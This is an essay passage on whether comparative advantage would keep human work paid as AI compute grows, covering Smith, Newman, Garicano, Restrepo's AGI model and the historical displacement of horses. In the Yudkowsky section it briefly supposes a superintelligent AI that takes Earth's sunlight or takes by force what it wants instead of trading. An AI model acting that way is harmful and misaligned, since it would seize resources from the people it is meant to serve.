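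Dealing with people also adds overhead. Newman expects that AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, even without counting the time needed to find someone suitable and agree on a price. The reader's defence, that AI would be too expensive to use instead, doesn't always work. In Smith's example, hiring a human doctor for an hour saves a fifth of a unit of compute. If an AI system needs a fifth of a unit to brief the doctor and check the results, the hospital saves nothing, whether compute costs $1 or $2,000. The doctor keeps the job only if briefing and checking take little compute or other people can do them.

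Newman's last practical objection is that the jobs left for people might change faster than people can retrain. Smith had raised this problem himself, imagining that AI took over medicine and then, ten years later, people had to take it back because compute had become more valuable elsewhere. By then, the medical schools would have declined. Newman complains that Smith mentions the danger without letting it affect his conclusion. The problem doesn't undermine Smith's argument about how people and AI should divide work once everyone has adjusted, but a doctor who spent ten years training for a job that lasted five would still be badly off.

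### What Smith and Newman agreed

The two then discussed the argument by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). Smith had already commented on the objections, so the emails concentrate on what Newman saw as the central problem. He asked Smith why a ruler of the planet who cared only about increasing material wealth would spend resources on feeding and housing inefficient human workers instead of building more chip factories. Compute is limited at any moment, but in the long run the ruler could make more.

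Smith compared this to a textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves, an outcome economists can still call efficient. He repeated that comparative advantage protects people only if something prevents the ruler from turning all the available energy into compute. When Newman asked whether investing in more compute would eventually outweigh everything else, Smith said he didn't know, because it depended on technology. Discussing Rock's Law, Newman suggested that companies could keep building the previous kind of factory even if the newest kind became too expensive, and Smith agreed.

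By the end of the exchange they had agreed that there should be plenty of human work if some natural limit stops people from efficiently building ever more AI. They also agreed that governments could get the same result by imposing a limit, or could share out wealth so that people didn't need jobs. If none of this happens, they thought, many people could become very poor. Smith added that this would happen only if AI also replaced human skills completely, since any skill that only people had would keep them valuable.

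Smith and Newman's remaining disagreement was about the future supply of compute. Newman does not expect a serious natural limit. The prices in Smith's example give some support to Newman's view. If a unit of compute brought in $2,000 and cost much less to produce, investors would have a strong reason to build more until the gap closed. Smith's argument requires that something stop them for as long as people depend on wages.

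### Too little compute or too little work

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano describes more precisely when abundant compute would put people out of work. He builds on a model from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) of how companies divide up knowledge work.

In the model, a person's knowledge is the fraction of problems that person can solve alone. Each worker takes on one problem at a time, and a solved problem is worth 1. A worker who gets stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable for help, but answering takes some of the helper's time. Companies therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and save the experts for difficult cases. AI agents can take either role. They all have the same knowledge, and each needs one unit of compute.

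Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is plentiful relative to human time but not plentiful enough to tackle every worthwhile problem. In one of their examples, the AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes half of a helper's time. An AI agent working alone produces 0.85 on average, so a unit of compute rents for 0.85.

In this example, someone who cannot solve any problems alone still has a job. Two such people can take on problems and pass their questions to one AI agent, and together the three produce 1.7. After the company pays 0.85 for the agent, each person can earn 0.425. By contrast, an expert who can solve every problem has time to answer two questions, which is enough to support about 13 AI agents because each gets stuck only 15% of the time. With this help, each agent produces 1 instead of 0.85, and the expert earns about 2 from the extra output.

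Both people are better off than before AI arrived, when the model's equations put their pay at about 0.36 and 1.58. But pay falls from about 1.00 to 0.85 for a person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's. A less capable AI would be worse for the least knowledgeable people. If it knew no more than an ordinary worker, it would compete with them for routine work without helping much on hard problems.

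As in Smith's example, a person who works with an AI helper earns a fixed fraction of the price of compute. Garicano compares compute to fuel and says that while it is scarce, employers pay people for using less of it. He also considers the case where there is more compute than there are problems to use it on. What happens then depends on whether AI is autonomous, meaning it can finish a job without a person doing any part of it.

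| | Price of a unit of compute | People with work | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute can handle | What an AI agent produces alone | Everyone | Workers and owners of compute |
| More compute than problems, autonomous AI | Zero | Only those who know more than the AI | Mostly whoever owns the problems |
| More compute than problems, AI needs a person | Zero | Everyone | Workers |

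Smith's hopeful scenario is the top row, where valuable work is more plentiful than compute. In the middle row, some compute sits idle, so nobody will pay to rent it and employers have no reason to hire people to save it. Work is now scarce, and income goes to whoever controls access to it, such as a company that holds a contract with a customer. If knowledge is evenly spread and the AI can solve 85% of problems, 85% of people lose their jobs. The others keep theirs by handling what the AI can't, which nobody could do once there was AGI.

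In the bottom row, compute is just as cheap, but every problem still needs a person to make a judgement, perform a physical act or take responsibility. Human time is then the bottleneck, so all income goes to workers. Pay also becomes more equal, because expertise adds less when everyone has a capable and almost free assistant. Ide and Talamàs study a similar case, in which AI can only give advice. In their numerical example, someone who can solve nothing alone earns 0.85, twice as much as when AI can also work independently. But limiting AI to advice reduces the earnings of the most knowledgeable people, and it lowers total output because some compute goes unused.

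### The cost of defining a new task

Garicano points out that companies can create more work for AI by turning people's vague needs into clear tasks. Someone has to specify each job, supply the right data, check the result and make it safe for a customer to pay for it. He calls this work the packaging cost. The Remote Labor Index shows how much checking can be involved, since it still relies on people to judge which of the AI's projects are acceptable.

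If packaging a task costs less than an AI agent can earn on it, companies keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare compute. Compute then has a price again, equal to what the agent earns minus the packaging cost, and human time has value because it saves compute. If packaging costs at least as much as the agent earns, companies stop creating tasks, and people who know less than the AI are out of work. Garicano concludes that mass redundancy requires autonomous AI, more compute than available work, and packaging costs high enough to stop companies from creating more tasks. Governments could make mass redundancy less likely by lowering packaging costs, for example through clearer liability rules and better access to data.

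He proves only that wages stay above zero. In the earlier example, an AI agent produces 0.85. If packaging a task costs 0.25, compute rents for 0.60, and the person who can solve nothing alone earns 0.30 with an AI's help. If packaging costs 0.80, compute rents for 0.05 and that person earns 0.025. Everyone is employed in both cases, but if that person needs 0.20 to live on, the wage is enough only in the first.

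The model also assumes that every solved problem is worth the same, however many companies have already solved. Smith and his reader disagreed about this. If each additional task is worth a little less than the one before, companies will eventually reach tasks that aren't worth packaging. Any compute left over then has no use, so its price falls to zero. Garicano believes there is still a vast amount to do, such as personalised education, continuous medical care, large-scale infrastructure and scientific discovery. That is a good reason to expect plenty of work for some time, but it doesn't show that useful work will always grow as fast as compute.

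### Why radiologists still have jobs

Garicano gives radiology as a real-world example of AI that needs a person. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the model detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. Yet demand for radiologists is at a record high, and Garicano reports that their wages are too.

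Expensive compute can't explain why radiologists still have well-paid work, since Mousa notes that CheXNet is fast, free and runs on a single consumer-grade chip. Garicano argues that a person stays involved in every case because real cases vary more than benchmark images do and someone has to be liable for mistakes. Radiologists also provide much of their value by managing patients' care and talking to people about the results, while the AI only classifies images. Radiology is thus evidence that people can keep well-paid work when AI still needs them, even where the AI is very cheap to run. It does not support Smith's claim that a shortage of compute would protect people from AI that could do the whole job.

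Some of the demand for radiologists is also unrelated to AI. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that an ageing population and rising cancer rates have increased the need for scans beyond what the workforce can handle. Hospitals would welcome tools that relieved the shortage, but the new algorithms still need extensive oversight and validation, and have not yet reduced workloads much.

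Smith also cites the strong demand for radiologists in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, published shortly after the repost, but only as evidence about the near future. He leaves open whether AI will eventually take over all human work. Radiologists' prospects depend largely on how long hospitals need a person for each case. If AI could manage whole cases and hospitals could legally rely on it, cheap compute would start to reduce demand for radiologists, and their pay would depend on whether there was still more useful work than AI could do.

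## What human work would be paid if AI could do every task

Smith's argument that people would keep their jobs holds only while compute is scarce, and the supply of compute is growing fast. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen in the long run if AI could do every task and compute grew without limit. He finds that people could still earn wages, and that some tasks might be done only by people. But nobody could earn more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, and almost all income would go to the owners of compute.

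### One equation and two premises

Restrepo uses one equation for the amount of each kind of work that gets done:

*X = L + Q/α*

Here *L* is the number of hours people spend on a task, *Q* is the compute assigned to it, and *α* is the compute needed to match one hour of human work. If matching an hour of winemaking takes 10 units of compute, then two hours of human work and 50 units of compute produce seven hours' worth of winemaking. Within a task, people and AI are perfect substitutes, meaning that one replaces the other at the same rate however much of either is in use. But *α* differs between tasks, so comparative advantage still exists.

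Restrepo's first premise, which is also his definition of AGI, is that *α* is finite for every task. This means that every task can be automated, but not that automating it is always worthwhile. If an hour of some task took a trillion units of compute, people would probably keep doing it. For physical work, *Q* also includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo applies the premise even to therapy. An AI therapist might make up for its lack of a human touch by always being available, knowing the patient perfectly and matching the world's best practitioners, so he treats that lack as a reason for a high *α*, not an infinite one.

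The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ more recently. One estimate of the long-run maximum is 10⁵⁴.

He also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles total output. Much of the later criticism concerns this assumption.

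### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo distinguishes work that is a bottleneck for growth from work that is not. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires ever more of it, or if an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. He suggests bottlenecks may include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security.

Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra hour of it stay below a fixed limit. Restrepo suggests that this includes crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. People may value these things highly, but an economy could keep growing without ever more of them. He stresses that what counts as supplementary depends on what people in the future want.

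The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode in which the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper, Fradkin recalls that many economists at the conference where Restrepo presented it took a bottleneck to be a step that AI cannot yet do without a person. In Restrepo's sense, AI can do all the bottleneck work.

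### Why AI would make both the bread and the wine

In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a talk on the paper, Restrepo uses bread and wine to explain why AI would not specialise in some necessary tasks and leave the rest to people, although Ricardo's example seems to suggest that it would.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Each of 100 people can make either one loaf of bread or one bottle of wine an hour, and a meal consists of one of each. Without AI, they make 50 meals an hour. AI needs 2 units of compute to match one person's hour of baking and 10 to match an hour of winemaking, so its comparative advantage is in bread.

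With 200 units of compute, AI bakes 100 loaves and people make 100 bottles, which gives 100 meals with nothing left over. With 1,400 units, AI can spend 400 on 200 loaves and 1,000 on 100 extra bottles, which gives 200 meals. If it spent all 1,400 on bread, it would bake 700 loaves, but 600 of them would have no wine.

| Units of compute | Meals if AI only bakes | Meals if AI does both | Hourly wage if AI does both | Labour share if AI does both |
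|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 meals | 100% |
| 1,400 | 100 | 200 | 0.83 meals | 42% |
| 12,200 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.83 meals | 8% |
| 131,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 0.83 meals | 0.8% |

If AI only baked, output would never exceed 100 meals. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck task that people do alone. As compute grows, the task either holds back the whole economy or becomes so valuable that it is worth moving some compute to it. AI therefore does at least part of all bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, and only supplementary work can stay wholly human.

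This is consistent with Ricardo, whose original example, as Restrepo notes, implies only that at least one of the two countries specialises. Here the people specialise, since all 100 of them make wine. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its opportunity costs set the price. If Portugal were vastly bigger than England, it would make cloth as well as wine, and a unit of cloth would trade for one and an eighth units of wine. England could not get a better price than that, however much Portugal grew.

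### The most a person could earn

Once AI makes both goods, an hour of human winemaking is worth the 10 units of compute it saves. The work of 100 people is equivalent to 1,000 extra units. Since a loaf and a bottle together take 12 units, the number of meals is (*Q* + 1,000)/12.

Restrepo shows that any economy meeting his assumptions ends up in this form. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

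*Y = A × (Q + C)*

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *A* is the output from one more unit of it, and *C* is the amount it would take to replace every worker. Before AGI, compute and people needed each other, so having more of one made the other more valuable. Now their contributions simply add up.

A worker's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace them. In the example, replacing a winemaker takes 10 units of compute, so a winemaker earns 10/12 of a meal, or 0.83. Replacing a baker takes only 2 units, so baking pays 0.17 meals, and everyone who can make wine does. People earn the most in whichever of their possible jobs would take the most compute to automate. But as compute rises from 1,400 units to 131,000, output grows 55-fold and the winemaker's wage stays at 0.83 meals.

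This ceiling is like the limit on what Smith's human doctor could charge, except that abundant compute could push the doctor's limit towards zero. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute instead levels off at *A*, because constant returns make the eleven-thousandth meal worth as much as the first.

In *Discussion*, a formal response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question this assumption of constant returns. They point out that Restrepo's output measure covers people's tastes as well as production. People can have enough of something, and as they get richer they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. If people had all the meals they wanted, the price of compute could fall to zero, as it does in Garicano's account when there is more compute than work, and the limit on a winemaker's wage would fall with it. Constant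 returns therefore make the model more favourable to workers than it might seem.

### How fast the labour share could fall

In the example, the 100 people together always earn about 83 meals. That is 42% of output when there are 1,400 units of compute, but less than 1% when there are 131,000. In general, once AI does all bottleneck work, the labour share can be at most

*C / (Q + C)*

This falls towards zero as compute grows, which also explains the paper's title. In the example, if half the people stopped working, output would fall by half without AI, but by 0.4% with 131,000 units of compute.

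Restrepo estimates *C* for the whole world from estimates of the brain's computing power. If each of 8 billion people is equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, *C* is between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Starting from 10²¹, the world's computing power would have to double about 16 times to match the lower figure and 23 times to match the higher one. At that point the labour share could be at most 50%, and seven more doublings would bring the limit below 1%.

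The starting figure is out of date because it is an estimate for early 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations per second in total.

| Operations a second per person | Doublings from 10²¹ until machines match people | Doublings from 1.5 × 10²² |
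|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 13 | 9 |
| 10¹⁶ | 16 | 12 |
| 10¹⁸ | 23 | 19 |

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months at the start of 2026. If that continued, 12 to 19 doublings would take about 7 to 11 years.

These numbers are very rough. Restrepo gives the low estimate for the brain as 10¹⁶ in one place and 10¹⁵ in another, and each factor of ten changes the answer by more than three doublings. The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute AI needs for the same work. A smartphone can multiply numbers faster than all humans combined, yet it performs far fewer operations a second than any of these estimates for a single brain. The formula also applies only after AI has taken over all bottleneck work, so machines could exceed the total computing power of human brains without the labour share falling.

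Benzell thinks there is a more than 90% chance that the labour share falls from about 60% to between 5% and 20% within a century of AGI. But he gives less than a 10% chance that it falls below 1%, because he doubts that AI could provide every service. Fradkin also thinks a share below 1% is unlikely, and both question how far a result about the infinite future applies to the next hundred years.

Income that workers do not receive goes to the owners of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so much of this income would go to the shareholders of a few companies unless there were some way of sharing it.

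### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AI, even though labour's share of income would shrink. His proof relies on imagining a zone where people live without AI.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 people moved to such a zone and worked as they did before AI. Together they would make 5 meals an hour, and the rest of the economy would lose the 8.3 meals their winemaking added. If they had added fewer than 5 meals, the move would have increased total output. But Restrepo assumes competitive markets that already get the most output from the available people and compute, so no move can increase it. A representative group of workers must therefore earn at least as much on average as before AI.

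The result holds for workers as a group but not for each worker. Suppose half the people could only bake and the other half could only make wine. With abundant compute, the bakers would earn 0.17 meals an hour and the winemakers 0.83. Average pay would be 0.5, as before AI, but the bakers would earn a third of that.

The comparison is also with a world without compute, not with the present. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. A zone that recreated today's economy would need today's computers as well as its workers, so the same proof would show only that the combined income from both did not fall.

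Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, and that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something else, such as land. Benzell adds that AI could draw investment away from the tools that make people productive. If building a robot pays better than building a computer for a person to use, people may end up with worse equipment than they have now. Fradkin calls it "ridiculous" to think that people could simply break away and rebuild their old economy.

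The assumption of constant returns matters here too, because it implies that a small zone would be as productive per person as a whole economy. Ten people could run a bakery, but not a hospital and the factories that supply it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) drop the assumption in *Organizing Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation's productivity depends on its size and on how well its members work together, and earlier automation models with constant returns are special cases of this model.

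Imas and colleagues give an example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When an AI about as capable as the average person working alone arrives, all 14 keep their jobs, because teams with complementary skills still outperform the AI. But the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI.

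These figures are a weaker counterexample to Restrepo's result than they appear. The teams' total pay falls by just under a third because the price of their product falls by that much, so together they could still buy about as much of it as before. They could buy less of anything whose price had not fallen. Restrepo's proof leaves out this loss because it measures wages in units of the economy's total output, as if everyone bought the same mixture of goods.

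### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages change on the way to full automation depends on what limits AI. Restrepo compares two extreme cases, assuming in both that all work is bottleneck work.

In the first case, the algorithms exist before there is enough compute to make them worth using. AI takes over a worker's possible tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least compute. As it takes over a task, the wage of the people doing it falls gradually with the price of compute, and they move to other tasks. Their wage then rises again until AI reaches the next task. Total wages rise throughout. When AI reaches the last task, which needs the most compute, the workers stay in it and their pay stays at the ceiling.

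In the second case, compute is plentiful but businesses lack the algorithms to use it for every task. Suppose there are 1,400 units of compute but AI cannot yet make wine. People make 100 bottles, and since spare bread is worthless, they receive the full value of the 100 meals, or one meal each. When AI becomes able to make wine, output immediately doubles and wages drop from 1 meal to 0.83. Workers lose the extra pay they earned for being the only ones who could do a necessary job. Restrepo shows that this always happens when AI becomes able to do the last task open to workers with a given skill. Wages fall 85% in Korinek and Suh's example for a similar reason, since the machines already existed and then became able to do more.

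Restrepo expects a mix of both cases. He suggests that very valuable uses of AI, such as scientific research, could take up so much compute that most other jobs would be safe for a time. Thompson and colleagues also expect a mix, because tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need and how quickly their algorithms improve.

Imas and colleagues show that people can lose their jobs suddenly even when AI improves smoothly. In one version of their example, AI gradually gets better at the tasks, and a firm that employs both people and AI slowly reduces its human staff to zero. In another, AI agents gradually get better at working together. All 12 coders and writers keep their jobs until all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and then they all lose them at once.

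### A necessary task that only people can do

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed". They argue that the main limit on growth will be people's capacity to check AI's work, rather than computing power. Somebody has to confirm that an AI agent did what was wanted and take responsibility if it did not. They say that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the two may share blind spots. Without enough human checking, the economy could produce more and more output that meets measurable targets but not people's real aims.

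If checking always needs a person, it is like wine before AI can make it, in that the number of checkers limits output and their pay rises with everything else. But an AI that could do every task could also do the checking, so this objection rejects Restrepo's first premise instead of showing that his conclusions don't follow from it. The objection is strong for current systems, as the Remote Labor Index shows, but Catalini and colleagues themselves warn that AI is taking over the junior work through which people become expert checkers.

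Thompson and colleagues also doubt that AI could replace everyone, and give the example of athletes, whose human struggle is part of what the audience pays for. However, they show that Restrepo's results hold even if AI cannot do every task, as long as it can do some set of tasks that can keep total output growing. An economy could have sports stars, or other workers whom AI can never replace, and still grow without most people's labour. Wages would keep rising with output only if growth depended on a task that only humans could do.

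### Whether compute can grow forever

Restrepo assumes that compute will grow and does not ask who would pay for it. The economist Brian Albrecht considers that problem in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that also predicted a labour share of zero. He argues that the share can rise or fall a long way under ordinary conditions, but can reach zero only in one of two extreme cases. Either people and machines are perfect substitutes throughout the economy, which he says would make labour worthless, or the amount of capital grows forever and much faster than labour.

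In Restrepo's model, workers still earn a share of income even when AI can replace them in both baking and winemaking. An hour of work is still worth 0.83 meals, and with 1,400 units of compute the labour share is 42%. That share approaches zero only if compute keeps growing, which is Albrecht's second condition and the decisive one.

Investors will keep adding capital only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If investors also want 3% for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33% of its price every year, however many machines there already are. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, but not all of it.

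The obsolescence part of Albrecht's argument is weaker than it looks. Hardware becomes obsolete because compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute falls by 25% a year, a unit that costs $100 today will cost about $24 in five years, and the yearly earnings needed to justify buying it will fall from $33 to $8. If the price stops falling, hardware stops becoming obsolete, and its earnings only have to cover wear and the wait to recover the money, perhaps 8% of its price a year. The argument is stronger where more compute brings diminishing returns, for example because data centres need land.

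Thompson and colleagues have more direct evidence that growth could slow. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by 8% a year in 2008–2013. Specialised AI chips have improved for longer, but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, more efficient hardware increased the effective compute behind language models only 45-fold, while better algorithms increased it 22,000-fold. Higher spending accounted for most of the overall improvement. Spending cannot grow much faster than the economy indefinitely, so the recent seven-month doubling time is a poor basis for forecasts over several decades.

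Even if compute stopped growing, wages would not necessarily recover. If it stopped at 1,400 units, the labour share in the example would stay at 42%, but the winemakers would still earn at most 0.83 meals an hour. The limit on pay applies as soon as AI does the bottleneck work, but the labour share falls to zero only if compute also keeps growing forever.

### Pay in the work left to people

Restrepo thinks that much of today's work may be supplementary, and that compute may go to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, leaving large parts of the labour market as they are. Some of these jobs could remain human indefinitely, even though AI could do them. Fortune (2026) summed up Restrepo's view of human skills as "Not obsolete—just irrelevant", which is too harsh on the jobs that people might keep.

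Suppose the economy in the example also has some potters who can do no other work. AI would need 20 units of compute to do an hour of a potter's work, and could make 1.67 meals with the same compute. If customers value the pots from that hour at only 0.6 meals, nobody will use AI to make them. Only the potters will make pots, and they will earn 0.6 meals an hour, less than the winemakers who work alongside AI.

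Their jobs are safe and their pay is low because the pots aren't worth enough to justify using AI to make them. If customers grew richer and came to value an hour's pots at more than 1.67 meals, making pots with AI would become worthwhile, and competition would bring the price back down. Pay in a job that hasn't been automated can therefore rise for a while, but only up to the cost of automating it. Restrepo calls this "stable employment but no growing wages" in his slides.

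Restrepo's extension of the model to scientific research gives a somewhat more hopeful result. In it, some of the compute goes into discovering better ways to produce everything. If compute grows by 10% a year, and this is enough to improve technology by 5% a year, output grows by about 15%. Although Restrepo does not emphasise it, his equation implies that wages would grow by 5%, because better technology also makes an hour of human work more productive. Workers would keep getting richer, even as the labour share approached zero. This depends on new inventions helping people as much as they help AI, which is doubtful if most of them are designed for machines to use.

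The model also leaves out the cost of living. A potter whose job is secure can keep doing it only if 0.6 meals an hour is enough to live on.

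## Horses and the cost of keeping a worker alive

Whether a potter can live on 0.6 meals an hour depends partly on what else the land and energy used to make those meals could produce. Ricardo's theorem doesn't cover this, because it concerns how two producers should divide their tasks and assumes that both survive whatever they earn. But people need resources to stay alive, and if those resources would earn more in another use, a worker's comparative advantage may not earn enough to pay for them.

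The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He points out that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". It leaves out the cost of feeding the workers, so it can't show whether their work is worth that cost.

### An acre of food or an acre of solar panels

Suppose an acre of land grows enough food for one person. Covered with solar panels, the same acre could power ten units of compute, each running a robot. In a day, a person can clean four rooms or process four invoices, while a unit of compute can clean four rooms or process 40 invoices. In the time it takes to clean one room, the person could process one invoice and the unit of compute could process ten, so the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning. If the person cleans, one unit of compute is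 free to process 40 invoices.

If a unit of compute rents for $10 a day, nobody will pay the person more than $10, because a machine would clean the same rooms for that price. The person can therefore offer at most $10 a day for the use of the acre. A machine owner can offer the $100 that ten units bring in, minus the daily cost of the panels, chips and robots:

| Hardware cost per unit of compute | Most a machine owner can pay for the acre | Most the person can pay | Who gets the acre |
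|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $80 | $10 | Machine owner |
| $6 | $40 | $10 | Machine owner |
| $9 | $10 | $10 | Either |
| $9.50 | $5 | $10 | Person |

The person cleans equally well in every row, but can outbid the machine owner only if hardware makes up more than 90% of the price of compute.

Better farming could keep the person alive if the land needed to feed someone shrank faster than its value to machine owners rose. If robots grew ten times as much food on each acre, a tenth of an acre would feed the person. With hardware at $6, that land would cost $4 a day, which a $10 wage easily covers. But if better panels also let each acre power 30 units, the acre would be worth $120 a day and a tenth of it would cost $12, more than the wage. The person could also afford food if good farmland were left over after machine owners had taken all they could use, because land would then be cheap.

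### What $77 of sunlight could buy

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. This part of the argument is about generosity, so it depends on what AI systems would care about.

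The other part of Yudkowsky's argument is that people probably couldn't buy the sunlight. He compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could pay for their sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

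A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply to Yudkowsky, guessed that an advanced AI could get three times as much electricity from the same sunlight as people do now, and use robot farms to grow more than ten times as much food. Another reader objected that comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, so it doesn't matter who produces more. That is true of dividing up tasks. But the opportunity cost of leaving sunlight to people is whatever the AI could have made with it, so it does matter here how much each can produce from the same sunlight.

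The reply makes a different point, that horses never traded with their owners because they could not refuse to work. An AI that could take what it wanted would not need to trade with people either. In the acre example, however, the person loses the land at ordinary market prices, without anyone using force.

### A minimum wage of 100 watts

Some people express the same objection in terms of energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts. In an online debate about Ricardo and AI, one participant called this a biologically imposed minimum wage. If an AI system could do better work on 10 watts, the energy that keeps one person alive could run ten such systems. The economist Ben Golub objected that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. Another participant replied that it has the same effect, because nobody can accept a wage they would starve on.

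Golub's distinction between a legal minimum wage and the cost of living matters for people who have other income. A legal minimum wage stops a company from hiring someone for less, even if that person would accept it. But wages don't have to cover the cost of living, so someone who can live on rental income or dividends can take a job that pays $2 a day.

The 100-watt figure also understates the cost of keeping a person alive. It comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about ten cents' worth of electricity at four cents per kilowatt-hour. But people can't eat electricity, and they need housing and medicine as well as food. The 10-watt AI needs chips and somewhere to put them, so a fair comparison would include the full cost of both.

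The blogger Charles Dillon uses present-day poverty to argue that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone enough to eat. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, and 78%, or around a billion people, cannot afford a healthy diet. Dillon adds that some people with cognitive disabilities would earn far less than the minimum wage in an open market, and that everyone would be in that position next to sufficiently capable AI. His examples show that markets can leave people without enough to live on, but not that AI will do this to most people, since the poverty he describes has other causes. Dillon thinks the two sides disagree mostly about how cheap and capable AI will become, and much less about economics.

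### From 27 million horses to three million

England had 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". Clark had thus already given a short answer when Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked exactly where the theory fails for horses.

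Until then, new technology had mostly been good for horses. The economist Tim H collects examples in *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025). A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut daily coaches from 29 to one within about three years, but trains brought so many goods and passengers to stations that horses were needed for the local journeys. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

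In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. They also estimate how much pulling power animals and tractors could supply:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, million horsepower | 19.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Tractors, million horsepower | none counted | 2.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 54.9 | 86.3 |
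| Animals' share of the total | 100% | 89% | 60% | 35% | 12% | 3% |

Animals' share of total power fell in the decade to 1920, but this was dilution, because the power they supplied rose slightly. Over the next 40 years, total power almost quadrupled while the power animals supplied fell by 86%. An observer in 1920 could not have predicted this displacement from the falling share alone.

A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and in 1915 the country's horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres. Those on farms also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960, horses and mules needed only 5 million acres of cropland. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture went to dairy and beef cattle. Tractors ran on fuel, so they didn't need the land themselves, unlike the machines in the acre example.

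Clark's explanation is incomplete, at least for the United States. Tim H notes that the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have made horses cheaper to keep. He suggests that horses were replaced anyway because the other costs of keeping them, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had not fallen. Olmstead and Rhode provide some support for this, reporting that by 1944 the tractor was saving farmers about 760 million hours a year in caring for draft animals, compared with 940 million in the fields. Similarly, cheap food might not be enough to keep people employed if housing and medical care stayed expensive.

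Yudkowsky's image of horses going to the glue factory is also somewhat misleading. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6%. The proportion rose later but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection, so numbers probably fell largely because farmers bred fewer replacements. For a population of workers to sustain itself, pay has to cover the cost of raising the next generation as well as the workers' own food. One participant in the online debate estimated that raising a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000.

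### Horses kept for pleasure

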